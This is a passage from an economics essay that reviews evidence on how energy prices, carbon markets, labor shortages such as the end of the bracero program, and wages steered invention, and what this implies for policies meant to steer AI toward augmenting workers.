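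The long-run elasticity was 0.354. If energy prices rise by 10% and stay there, energy technologies' share of patents eventually rises by about 3.5%. The model assumes that inventors judge future prices from past ones and give each earlier year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. After n years, the part of the full response that has arrived is therefore

1 − 0.829ⁿ

This comes to 17% after one year, 61% after five and 85% after ten.

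Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns, since newer energy patents were less likely to be cited and so gave later inventors less to build on. This weakens the case that a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect.

Much besides the price of oil changed in the 1970s, so evidence from a single country can't fully isolate the effect of prices. Ley, Stucki and Woerter compared industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years and found nearly the same response. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions was 4.8% higher.

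The most convincing price study, *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), separated patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars from patents on combustion engines. Carmakers face different fuel prices depending on where their customers live. The study estimated each firm's exposure to each country's prices from where the firm had patented before the study period. If one firm filed 60% of its early patents in Germany and another filed 20% there, a 10% rise in German fuel prices would raise the average price facing the first firm's customers by 6% and the second's by 2%, assuming prices were equal everywhere beforehand. A worldwide shock would affect both firms, so a difference in what they invent afterward is probably a response to German prices.

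*Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, a review by Hémous and Olsen (2021), reports that a 10% increase in fuel prices raised clean patents by about 10% and lowered dirty ones by about 5%. Firms that had invented dirty technologies tended to keep doing so. In simulations, this path dependence widened the gap between clean and dirty knowledge when policy stayed the same, but it reduced the fuel price increase needed for clean technology to catch up by 2020.

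This result matters for AI because the carmakers responded to costs that their customers paid. Several of the proposals for steering AI depend on a similar response from developers, since they act on the firms that buy AI.

But prices do not always push inventors in the intended direction. Noailly and Smeets applied a similar method to electricity and found that expensive fossil fuels led to more renewable inventions but also to many more fossil-fuel inventions, because firms looked for ways to burn less fuel. A tax on computing power could have the same side effect, giving developers a reason to build AI that does a person's job with less computing, which would not make the job any safer.

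Aghion and other co-authors later found that carmakers also produced more clean inventions where consumers cared more about the environment, especially where competition was intense. The growth in environmental concern and competition between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012 had as much effect on clean invention as a 40% increase in fuel prices. This gives some support to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's proposal for stricter antitrust enforcement. However, they worry that AI's buyers want to cut payroll, and more competition to serve those buyers could mean more automation.

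### The European carbon market

In 2005 the European Union began to require more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hold a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emitted. Firms could buy and sell the permits. The rules covered only large sites, such as steel plants that could produce more than 2.5 tons an hour, so one company could be covered and a similar one exempt because of the size of a single plant.

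In *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) matched 3,428 firms regulated under the carbon market with 4,373 unregulated firms in the same country and industry, with similar sales, age and patent records. They compared how each group's low-carbon patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009. The regulated firms filed 316 low-carbon patents in the second period, compared with an estimated 232 without the carbon market.

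| | Matched regulated firms | All regulated firms in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3,428 | 5,568 |
| Extra low-carbon patents | 84 | 183 |
| Increase in these firms' low-carbon patents | 36.2% | 9.1% |
| Increase in all low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office | 0.38% | 0.83% |

The two percentages for the firms' own patents differ because the biggest inventors had no good match. The 2,140 regulated firms left out of the comparison filed 1,873 low-carbon patents, about six times as many as the matched firms. The second column assumes that the omitted firms responded as the matched firms did, by up to two extra patents each. This method provides no way to check that assumption.

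The carbon market accounts for only about 2% of the surge in European low-carbon patenting after 2005. Regulated firms didn't cut back on other research, since their other patents rose by 1.9%. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 companies likely to supply or buy the relevant technology and found no convincing sign that they had responded.

The low price of permits explains much of this. It averaged about €10 a ton in those years and was often close to zero. Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculate that a €10 price would raise industrial energy prices by about 5% at most, which would increase the relevant patents by a little under 2%, based on the American estimate. Most of the cuts in emissions probably came from power companies running gas plants ahead of coal plants, which required no invention. The carbon market is therefore evidence that a weak incentive has a weak effect. Similarly,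 a small change in how software and labor are taxed might change which existing tools firms use long before it changed what developers build.

### When cheap gas pulled research the other way

New drilling methods raised American production of natural gas from shale more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so emissions from American power plants fell. But cheap gas also made improving renewable energy less profitable. Renewable energy's share of American patent applications dropped from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016.

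Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, argue that the shale gas boom helped cause the collapse in green patenting relative to fossil-fuel patenting. Using data on 32 countries from 1978 to 2016, they found that when gas prices were 10% higher, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents by domestic inventors was about 2.5% higher two years later. They call this a correlation, and it is too weak to explain the collapse by itself, since even a halving of gas prices would have lowered the ratio by only about 16%. Their method removes anything that affected all countries in the same year, including any worldwide response by inventors, so the full effect could be larger. The decline also occurred in France and Germany, which do not exploit shale gas. That may be because European inventors sell in America, or because the easiest green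 inventions had already been made.

The larger claims come from a model of the American electricity industry. In the model, the gas boom lowers emissions by about 4.5% at first, but by 2100 they are 30% to 35% higher than they would have been without the boom. If American policy had stayed as it was between 2006 and 2020, research would have stayed focused on fossil fuels permanently. Permanent support at the level of the Inflation Reduction Act, the law that expanded American subsidies for clean energy, prevents this, though the shift to clean energy still comes much later than it would have without the boom. Congress cut much of that support in 2025, so the simulation with permanent support no longer describes American policy.

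A projection to 2100 depends heavily on the model, but the mechanism is relevant to AI. A technology that is a little better and cheaper than the old one can draw researchers away from one that would eventually have been much better. In the model used by Acemoglu and colleagues, the gas boom would have made people considerably better off if the government had also raised carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, so they don't conclude that the United States should have left the gas in the ground.

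### Paying for research or guaranteeing buyers

Governments have supported clean energy by paying for research and by creating demand, as Germany did when it promised owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity. Different policies suit technologies at different stages. Johnstone, Haščič and Popp compared rich countries and found that broad rules, such as a requirement that utilities supply some renewable power, mostly encouraged invention in wind energy, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Solar power was further behind and needed subsidies of its own. Under a broad rule, a utility buys the cheapest power that qualifies. A hospital with a general subsidy for pro-worker AI would probably also buy the cheapest tools that qualify, so the subsidy would help tools that are nearly ready and do little for more ambitious ones.

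Research grants can reach those earlier projects. The US Department of Energy ranks small companies that apply for research money, so the economist Sabrina Howell could compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. Those that won grants filed more patents, survived more often and attracted more venture capital, and the effects were stronger for firms that were probably short of cash. The department had to choose a field and rank proposals, but it didn't have to know which product would succeed.

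It is harder to say which kind of support made solar panels cheap. A study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues attributes about 60% of the worldwide fall in their cost between 1980 and 2012 to public and private research, which let manufacturers grow larger crystals and cut them into thinner wafers. Larger factories and production experience also lowered costs. Research subsidies can't be credited with the full 60%, because companies paid for part of the research, and they had more reason to do so when governments guaranteed them customers. In China, new inventions appear to account for about half of the fall in wind turbine prices between 1998 and 2012, so large-scale manufacturing, for which the country is known, was probably not the only cause.

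The strongest response to any policy in this literature followed a restriction on a specific product. The Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, has regulated chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, since 1989. Chemists knew exactly which substances they had to replace, and Eugenie Dugoua found that patents on substitutes increased by 4,000% relative to patents on similar molecules.

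### How well the comparison with AI holds

Carbon emissions are easy to measure because they depend on how much fuel a plant burns, and a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Worker replacement has no comparable measure, because a firm that buys software may cut jobs, leave vacancies unfilled or grow without hiring, and its accounts won't show which of these the software caused. The harm also varies, since some displaced workers lose a large wage premium while others find similar work at similar pay.

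Clean and dirty inventions are also easier to tell apart. Examiners at the European Patent Office, with help from outside specialists, labeled every patent in its files that covers technology for limiting climate change. They could do this because an electric motor is physically different from a combustion engine. AI tools that help workers may not differ visibly from those that replace them.

Fuel taxes are a better model for AI policy than clean-energy subsidies because they don't require governments to sort technologies. Lower taxes on employment could work in a similar way, making every machine that competes with a person slightly less attractive, just as a fuel tax does for every engine that burns gasoline. Governments could base the tax cut on payroll records, which already count workers and their earnings. The drawback is cost, since employers would also receive the tax cut for workers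 whom no machine threatens.

Rules that specify a technology can lead inventors to do only what the rule requires. Before 1990, American regulators required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of their sulfur dioxide. Popp found that inventors made the scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. After Congress replaced the requirement with tradable permits, there were fewer scrubber patents, but the new scrubbers removed more sulfur. If a law required a person to approve each decision an AI system makes, developers would have a similar reason to make approval quick and cheap, whether or not the person's judgment affected the decision.

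Clean electricity can replace most uses of dirty electricity, but better solar panels don't improve coal plants, so research on clean energy can build a lead of its own. With AI, tools that augment workers and tools that replace them can run on the same underlying model. This makes redirection easier in one respect, because pro-worker tools don't start decades behind. But public money spent on better models for nurses would also improve the models that automate office work, and competitors could more easily erase a lead in pro-worker tools. Policy would have to steer the products that companies build with the models, and the effect may last only as long as the policy does.

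Inventors responded to energy prices within a few years, but the resulting technologies took decades to become cheap. Software is quicker to build and sell than power plants, so AI developers could respond faster than energy companies did. Governments also have less time to act, because a policy written for the tasks AI can do now may soon be out of date, whereas a carbon tax set in 1990 would still have applied to much the same coal and oil in 2020.

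People also agree less about the goal of automation policy than about the goal of climate policy. Hémous and Olsen find "a strong case for a green innovation policy" in the energy research but consider it an open question whether governments should encourage or hinder automation. Climate policy aims to cut emissions, so a government can judge a clean technology by how much carbon it saves. But a policy that reduced automation could still leave workers worse off.

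## Evidence from agriculture: scarce farm labor and the halt to labor-saving research

Agriculture is a closer comparison with AI than energy is, because the input that became scarce was labor. Twice in the twentieth century, some American farms suddenly lost a large part of their workforce while others did not, so economists can compare them to see whether farmers and inventors turned to machines. Agriculture is also the nearest precedent for steering research away from replacing workers. In 1979 the US secretary of agriculture said he would stop funding research that reduced the need for farmworkers, and a group of farmworkers and small farmers sued the University of California for doing such research.

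### When the workers left

In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Black sharecroppers and laborers did much of the farm work there. White planters controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards beat people who tried to leave and forced men to work on the levees. Afterward, many Black families moved to Northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared 163 counties in four Southern states by how much of each had flooded. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and it was still lower in 1950. Farmers in the flooded counties then mechanized, and by 1940 the value of their equipment had risen 46% to 81% relative to dry counties, depending on which other county differences the estimate controls for.

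The gap in equipment barely existed in 1930 and grew for decades, so farmers were doing more than replacing what the flood had destroyed. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, show no similar change. Land values in the flooded counties didn't jump, which helps explain why the planters had tried so hard to keep their workers. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to affect what anyone invented, so their evidence is about which machines farmers bought. Yang's *Time to Accumulate* (2024) found a similar effect from the much larger migration out of the South between 1940 and 1970, which raised capital per worker in farming and manufacturing until at least 2010.

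The end of the Bracero program was a big enough shock to affect invention. From 1942 to 1964, the program let Mexican farmworkers, called braceros, take seasonal jobs on American farms under agreements with Mexico. At its height, it supplied almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it to improve pay and employment for American farmworkers.

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched patent texts for the names of 16 crops and found 2,563 American patents on harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. Just before the bracero program ended, foreign workers made up 55% of the seasonal workforce in lettuce but only 2% in tobacco. For each additional percentage point of foreign workers in a crop's workforce, patents for that crop rose by 3.3% after 1964. If braceros did 30% of the work in one crop and 20% in another, patents for the first rose by about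 39% relative to the second. The increase reached its full size within about four years, so inventors probably had some machines nearly ready. But it lasted at least 15 years, which a backlog of unfinished machines can't explain.

To find out whether these inventions replaced workers, San had to solve the sorting problem that critics of steering describe. A 1973 patent for a mechanical grape harvester, a machine that plainly does a picker's job, doesn't contain the words "labor", "job" or "replace". San therefore compared types of farm work instead of reading each patent. Harvesting took about half of all labor hours, and patents for it rose by 3.1% for each percentage point of foreign workers. Cultivating took about a quarter, and patents for it rose by 0.9%. Soil preparation took about 15%, and patents for it did not clearly change. If inventions for the most labor-intensive work tend to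 be labor-saving, this suggests that scarcity particularly encouraged labor-saving machines.

San's result also gives some support to the self-correcting force in Acemoglu and Restrepo's race model, because it implies that plentiful labor discourages machines that replace people.

American farmworkers gained little from the end of the bracero program, which was supposed to help them. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros in 1955. In their model, if braceros were 30% of a state's seasonal farmworkers and farmers changed nothing after losing them, wages would rise by about 12%. If farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used but could not change their methods or crops, wages would rise by about 3%. The data rule out both increases, since wages rose no faster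 in the states that lost the most workers. Farms there did not hire more Americans either.

Unauthorized workers could have taken the braceros' places and kept wages down, but Clemens and colleagues found little sign of this in the first few years. More than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much immediately afterward.

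Farmers' responses depended on whether a suitable machine existed. Tomato and cotton growers mechanized, and their output dipped only briefly. No such machine existed for crops such as lettuce and strawberries. Clemens and colleagues examined six crops of this kind, and production of five fell and stayed lower. Farmland also lost value in the counties that had depended on braceros, according to San. A government that makes labor scarce or expensive can therefore change what people invent, but the inventions will probably replace workers, and wages may not rise.

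### The tomato harvester

California growers mechanized the harvest of processing tomatoes, used in sauce and ketchup, very quickly because public researchers had already built the machine. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, worked on it for more than a decade at the University of California, Davis. Their early prototypes broke down on clods of dirt and crushed the tomatoes, and Hanna's department treated the project as a joke, as Carlisle-Cummins (2015) recounts in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine*. Hanna eventually bred a tougher tomato that came off its stem easily, and a local manufacturer was selling harvesters by 1961.

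California growers bought few tomato harvesters while they could hire braceros, who were about 80% of the pickers. In 1961, 25 machines harvested about 0.5% of the state's crop. The machine-harvested share rose to 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021). The end of the bracero program did not affect Ohio's tomato growers, and they did not make the same switch.

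Hanna and Lorenzen started work on the harvester when labor was cheap and growers had little use for one. Labor costs later determined when growers adopted it, but growers could switch within a few years only because the university had kept funding the research. Public money can therefore produce a technology years before there is much of a market for it. Supporters of steering AI hope public funding can do the same for tools that help workers.

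The harvester paid off only on large farms, and by 1971 the number of tomato growers had fallen by 82%. According to *Alternatives to Immigrant Labor*, a Center for Immigration Studies report by the agricultural researchers Yoav Sarig, James Thompson and Galen Brown, California used 13.5 million hours of labor a year in the early 1960s to produce 2.3 million tons of processing tomatoes. By the late 1990s it used 3.8 million hours to produce more than 10 million tons. Labor per ton fell by about 94%, but total hours fell by only 72% because output more than quadrupled.

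Estimates of the jobs lost to the harvester range from 18,000, the figure opponents gave in court, to 32,000, which Carlisle-Cummins reports. Both estimates probably attribute too many of the losses to the machine. If four in five pickers were braceros, the government had already excluded most of the people whose work the machine took over. The machine still eliminated jobs that the government had meant to open to Americans.

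Some of the jobs came back and then disappeared again. By 1976 growers had planted so many more tomatoes that the harvest employed 27,000 people, according to The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*. But they had also begun buying electronic sorters, which used light sensors to pick out unripe fruit and cut the crew on each harvester from 15 to 20 people to two to six. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that sorters replaced 5,000 workers in that year's harvest and that those who still found work had to accept 25 cents an hour less. A professor at Davis had been the first to apply this kind of sorting to farm machinery, and 250 unemployed tomato workers picketed the campus in August 1976.

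### Bergland's refusal and the California lawsuit

In 1979 Bob Bergland, a farmer and President Jimmy Carter's secretary of agriculture, said that he would not put federal money into "any project that reduces the need for farm labor". Taken literally, this would rule out research on better hoes as well as harvesters. In his January 1981 foreword to USDA's *A Time to Choose*, he described a less sweeping approach, in which officials and public advisers were working on guidelines to ensure that publicly funded mechanization research served the public as a whole. The Carter administration left office that month.

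Meanwhile, the California Agrarian Action Project and 15 farmworkers had sued the University of California. They argued that its research favored large farms and machinery companies, and that the tomato harvester, which cost $175,000, had driven 3,500 growers out of business. The university replied that its research helped consumers and farms of every size, and that the lawsuit was a political attack on academic freedom.

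Both sides claimed to be protecting consumers. Critics pointed out in The Nation that the price of canned tomatoes had risen 111% since 1964, compared with 90% for food in general. But this doesn't show that the harvester raised prices, because growers who had lost most of their pickers would have faced higher costs without it. Defenders also say the industry would have moved to Mexico without the harvester, which is plausible but equally hard to test.

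By 1987 the plaintiffs had dropped or lost all but one of their original claims, which relied on the Hatch Act of 1887, the law that first gave federal money to agricultural research stations. Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that this act and later laws required the university to put the interests of small family farmers first. He added that Congress wanted the research to contribute to "the maintenance of maximum employment". Marsh gave the university 90 days to produce a plan for revising its $116-million-a-year research program, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*. Only about $4 million of the annual budget came from the federal government, but that money helped support 528 of the university's 1,327 projects.

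The university appealed and won in 1989. According to the Center for Immigration Studies paper, the only requirement that survived was that the committee reviewing projects include someone representing the public interest.

### What the halt changed

Public research on harvest machines did shrink, and it stayed small after Bergland left. Around 2000, Sarig and his co-authors wrote that the Department of Agriculture had only one such project, with little funding. Most others had ended, much of the expertise was gone, and researchers in other countries were doing most of the work.

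The lawsuit probably contributed to this even though the university won. Philip Martin, an agricultural economist at Davis, told CapRadio that young engineers and plant scientists soon saw that labor-saving research "was not going to help their career" and moved on. Acemoglu and colleagues do not propose a way to change what AI researchers admire. In agricultural engineering, a public fight seems to have changed what researchers wanted to work on, although it drove them away from one subject without giving them another.

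Mechanization also slowed. After the Bracero program ended, the machine-harvested share of tart cherries and prunes had risen from less than 10% to more than 80% in six to eight years. Using 1977 employment figures, *Labor's Dwindling Harvest* forecast that machines would eliminate at least 38,000 peak-season jobs in California by 1982 and up to 128,000 by 1987. But mechanization did not spread at the steady pace experts had predicted. Around 2000, American growers still harvested 40% to 45% of their fruit acreage and 20% to 25% of their vegetable acreage entirely by hand.

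It is much less clear that Bergland caused the slowdown. Sarig and his co-authors blame him in part, but they had spent years working on harvest machines and had an interest in the funding. Their paper also gives two other causes. Growers had plenty of workers between 1980 and 1995, many of them unauthorized immigrants, so they had little reason to buy machines. Machines also bruised fruit too badly for the fresh market, a problem growers had already run into when they tried harvesting apples mechanically in the 1970s. Baur and Iles, in *Replacing humans with machines*, likewise trace differences in mechanization among California crops before 1980 to a mix of causes, including biology, supply chains and beliefs about labor and race.

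San's results suggest that abundant labor alone would have discouraged labor-saving invention. If so, the self-correcting force did operate in agriculture after 1980, but it slowed mechanization only because farm labor was cheap, so it did not help the workers.

Equipment makers and growers also kept developing harvesters for hot peppers, sweet corn and snap beans, some of which public researchers had begun. In 1995 Florida's citrus growers themselves started paying inventors. AI development depends far less on public money than harvest research did, so withdrawing that money would probably do even less to slow the automation of office work.

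There is no good evidence that farmworkers gained from the halt. The number of farm jobs in California kept falling, according to CapRadio. Sarig and his co-authors argue that workers lost, because growers can afford to pay more to people who harvest more. But growers don't have to share that gain with workers, and the tomato workers who kept their jobs after the electronic sorters arrived took a pay cut. The halt may have preserved some hard, seasonal jobs, but it didn't improve them.

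Improving farm jobs would have required research on labor aids, which make picking less exhausting and reduce injuries but leave the work to people. These are more common in Italy, Spain, Australia and Israel than in the United States. Bergland's wording didn't exclude them, but refusing to fund harvesters did not create a program to develop them. Growers had little reason to ask for one, since labor aids alone rarely cut costs. A government that wanted them would probably have had to pay for the research and help growers buy the equipment.

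The dispute did produce some new research programs. The university opened a Small Farm Center in 1979, and a state bill that the Agrarian Action Project helped write in 1985 led to a program on sustainable agriculture. Carlisle-Cummins credits both with helping to create California's local food movement. This is evidence that political pressure can start research as well as stop it, but both programs served farmers rather than farmworkers.

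## Evidence from manufacturing: wages, aging and the invention of robots

The end of the bracero program encouraged inventors to develop machines that replace farmworkers, but it was one event in one country. Manufacturers all over the world buy machines, and wages have risen faster in some countries than in others, so economists can use manufacturing to measure how strongly inventors respond to labor costs. The most careful attempt is *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

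### Which machines replace workers

San could not identify labor-saving farm machines from the wording of their patents. Hémous and colleagues reduced this problem by classifying groups of patents instead of single ones. They used patent offices' detailed technology codes to build about 2,100 categories of machinery, then searched about 268,000 European patent applications for words that earlier research had connected with automation, such as "robot". If more than 48% of the patents in a category contained at least one of these words, they classed every patent in that category worldwide as automation.

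This method misclassifies some patents, and the result depends on how automation is defined. Hémous and colleagues looked for machines that take over tasks from workers, and classed about 9% of machinery patents as automation. Mann and Püttmann counted any device that works without human intervention, including many elevators and printing machines, and classed about 30% of the same patents as automation. Their broader definition may be one reason they linked automation patents to more jobs.

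As a check, Hémous and colleagues traced the patents to the American industries that use the machines. Between 1980 and 1998, industries with a larger share of automation in their machinery lost more routine work, and their labor share fell further.

### Wages in 41 countries

Makers of automated machinery sell internationally. Siemens, the largest automation inventor in the study, earned only 14% of its 2018 revenue in Germany. Hémous and colleagues therefore estimated the wages that each firm's customers pay. As in the study of carmakers and fuel prices, they inferred where a firm sells from where it had patented, here between 1971 and 1994. They then averaged wages across 41 countries, giving more weight to the firm's likely markets and to larger economies.

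In the stricter versions of the test, Hémous and colleagues compared only firms from the same home country, so that a tax reform or recession there would not distort the result.

The 3,236 firms in the study produced more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. When the wages of low-skill workers (those without a high-school diploma) were 1% higher, firms filed 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. Suppose Italy makes up 30% of one firm's market and 10% of a similar firm's, and wages start out equal everywhere. If low-skill wages in Italy rise by 10%, the first firm should file roughly 4% to 10% more automation patents than the second.

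The same firms' other machinery patents, such as those for saving energy or making machines more reliable, showed no clear response. A boom in demand for machinery that also raised wages is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should have encouraged both kinds of invention. Hémous and colleagues also repeated the analysis 4,000 times, each time randomly giving each country another country's wage history. The resulting effects averaged about zero, and in eight of nine specifications fewer than one in ten was as large as the effect found with the actual wages.

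Higher wages for college graduates had the opposite effect, reducing automation patents by about as much. Factories need skilled people to program and maintain automated machines, so the machines are less attractive when those people are expensive. If all wages rise by the same percentage, the two effects roughly cancel. A smaller pay gap between the workers whom machines replace and the workers who run them encourages this kind of automation.

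The study also has evidence on path dependence. Firms invented more automation when their researchers worked in countries where others had invented a lot of it. Unlike the carmakers, firms that had already invented a lot of automation themselves did not specialize further in it. In a simulation of a permanent 10% cut in the pay gap, automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the increase came from knowledge spreading from other inventors. A government seeking a lasting change in direction might therefore have to influence a whole research community rather than just a few firms. The simulation holds wages fixed, so it leaves out the self-correcting force in Acemoglu and Restrepo's race model.

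### When labor becomes cheaper

Germany's Hartz reforms, introduced between 2003 and 2005, provide a test in the other direction. They cut long-term unemployment benefits, loosened the rules on temporary work, subsidized wages for people who were hard to place in jobs and lowered social contributions on low-paid jobs. Low-skill labor costs stopped growing while high-skill costs kept rising. Hémous and colleagues looked at machine makers based outside Germany, because the reforms could have affected German firms in many other ways.

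Before the reforms, foreign firms that sold more to Germany were slightly increasing their automation patenting relative to other firms. After 2005, the trend reversed. By 2010, a firm with 10% of its market in Germany had cut its automation patents by about a quarter relative to a firm with no German sales. The same firms' other machinery patents did not follow this pattern.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. German low-skill wages fell by about 12% relative to high-skill wages between 2003 and 2008. For a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany, the relative low-skill wage averaged across all its customers fell by only about 1.2%, so at the study's elasticity of 2.5, its automation patents should have fallen by about 3%. Hémous and colleagues treat their estimates as consistent, but they apply the elasticity to the whole German change, which would be appropriate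 for a firm that sold only in Germany. The gap between more and less exposed firms also began to close after 2010, either because the effect of the reforms was temporary or because the financial crisis interfered with it.

Immigration has had similar effects. Alexander Danzer, Carsten Feuerbaum and Fabian Gaessler (2020) studied a German policy that settled immigrants in particular regions, so the immigrants had not chosen those regions for their jobs. They found that an increase in a region's labor supply discouraged automation inventions there. In American manufacturing, Ethan Lewis (2011) found that plants adopted fewer automated machines where immigration had raised the number of low-skill workers relative to middle-skill ones. Hémous and colleagues calculate from Lewis's results that adoption rises by about 3.6% when low-skill wages rise by 1% relative to high-skill wages. This is close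 to their own estimate for invention, though the calculation relies on several assumptions.

### Aging and robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that an aging population can also create a shortage of factory workers, because middle-aged and younger people do most manual production work. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots and other automation, and produced more automation inventions. Within the United States, areas that aged faster had more robot-related activity. The response to aging was stronger in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers. In industries that were easier to automate, productivity rose and the labor share fell relative to other industries.

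Countries that age quickly differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker than one between firms. But robots can't have caused the aging, because the number of 40-year-olds today depends mostly on births 40 years ago.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of aging on manual machine tools, non-automatic machines or computers, which they consider more broadly labor-augmenting. This may be the most important finding for supporters of steering. Employers short of production workers bought machines to replace them, but there is no sign that they bought more tools for the remaining workers.

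Labor scarcity can also discourage automation. Cäcilia Lipowski's *No Teens, No Tech* (2024) reports that shortages of young workers hindered firms' investment in technology. This fits the theory too, since firms have less reason to buy a technology that needs workers they can't find.

### Where new kinds of work come from

All of this evidence concerns machines that replace people. Supporters of steering also want more inventions that create new tasks, but such inventions are harder to find in patent records. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to look for them.

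Autor and colleagues started with an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When clerks keep seeing a title that doesn't fit any entry, the bureau may add it, as it did with mental-health counselor in 1970 and sommelier in 2010. They compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and removed titles that were only new names for old jobs.

They then used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to compare American patents with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles, which describe what the occupation produces. A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails matched the service nail technicians provide, so it counted as augmentation. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the tasks of laundry workers,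 so it counted as automation even though the coat is not a machine.

A patent can augment one occupation and automate another. For example, a patent on storing confidential information augmented computer scientists but automated the work of billing clerks. Occupations with many augmenting patents also tended to have many automating ones, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980.

Augmentation and automation patents still had different effects. When an occupation had 10% more augmentation patents, new job titles appeared about 2% faster over a decade. Automation patents had no clear effect on new titles. To check that the patents were not just following growing occupations, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from 20 years earlier to predict later waves of patents. The table shows the effect on employment.

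| 10% more patents of this kind | Change in employment per decade, 1940–1980 | Change in employment per decade, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation | −0.28% (not clearly different from zero) | −0.51% |

The figures suggest that augmentation has become less helpful to workers and automation more harmful, as Acemoglu and Restrepo also found with industry data. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too new to settle this. New work also seems to pay better. In 1940, workers with new job titles earned about 6% more than similar workers in the same broad occupation, though they may have had skills that the census did not record.

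Demand for what an occupation produces also affects how much new work it gains. After 1990, occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports gained fewer new job titles, a shortfall they had not shown in the 1970s and 1980s. Occupations gained more new titles where changes in the age of the American population raised demand. These changes help explain new titles among waiters, housekeepers and licensed practical nurses, while augmentation patents better explain those among electrical engineers and computer systems analysts. If governments spent more on care but workers' tools did not improve, the new work might therefore be mostly low-paid.

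In Autor and colleagues' theory, growing demand encourages inventors to produce both augmenting and automating technology. But they tested the effect of demand on job titles rather than patents, so they can't say which kind it favors. They also leave open how strongly either kind of invention responds to incentives. Hémous and colleagues estimate this response for automation in machinery, but there is no comparable estimate for augmentation, which is the one needed for a subsidy for pro-worker tools.

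### The problem with making labor expensive

These results are a problem for anyone who wants both higher pay and less automation. Hémous and colleagues repeated their analysis with minimum wages from 22 countries and found that a 1% higher minimum wage was associated with about 2% more automation patents, though the estimates using only foreign minimum wages were less certain. The Hartz reforms discouraged automation, but partly through measures that most supporters of steering would oppose, such as cutting unemployment benefits.

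One country's minimum wage probably has only a modest effect on what people invent, because machine makers sell worldwide. The United States made up about a fifth of the average firm's market in the study. If the American minimum wage rose by 10%, the average minimum wage across that firm's markets would rise by about 2%, and the firm would file about 4% more automation patents. But American employers would face the full 10% increase when deciding whether to buy existing machines.

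In theory, a wage floor can encourage firms to make low-paid workers more productive, as in the earlier warehouse example. If this were common, the machine makers' other patents should have risen with low-skill wages, but they did not clearly do so. Those patents cover improvements such as energy saving as well as tools for workers, so the total could hide a small response.

Payroll taxes also raise the cost of labor, but their effect on automation depends on whose pay they cover. Since higher wages for high-skill workers discourage automation of this kind, a tax at the same rate on all pay should do little to encourage it. A tax that stops at an earnings ceiling raises the cost of low-paid workers by a larger percentage, so it should encourage automation. Cutting the tax on low pay would discourage it and, unlike a wage cut, would not reduce workers' take-home pay. The Hartz reforms included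 such a cut, but they combined it with so many other changes that Hémous and colleagues could not isolate its effect.

### From factory work to professional work

These estimates come from machinery that mostly does manual work, while AI can also do the work of people with degrees, so the effect of high-skill wages might reverse. High engineering salaries discourage factories from buying robots that need engineers, but they could encourage factories to buy software that does the engineering. According to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, Hémous and colleagues call for research on this. If the effect does reverse, a payroll tax on professional salaries would encourage AI that replaces professionals, and the two wage effects that cancel out for machinery would reinforce each other.

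AI developers may also respond less to wages than the inventors of robots did. As in the race model, wages matter less to inventors when a machine costs far less than the worker it replaces. Where AI is already that cheap, a moderate change in wages or payroll taxes would have little effect on what developers build.

AI companies also sell much the same model in many countries and to many occupations, so pay in any one country or occupation matters less to them than it does to a maker of welding robots. Pay probably matters more to firms that build specialized products on those models, such as tools for radiologists or insurance clerks.

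Repeating the study for AI would be difficult because developers can keep much of their work secret instead of patenting it. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) applied Autor and colleagues' distinction to AI patents. That analysis can show which occupations AI might affect, but not whether wages led inventors to choose them.

Much of the augmentation since 1980 has been in professional work, and 74% of professionals in 2018 held specialties that did not exist in 1940. If developers now find it more profitable to automate this work than to augment it, displaced workers will have fewer good jobs to move into than in the past.

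## Can anyone tell augmenting AI from replacing AI?

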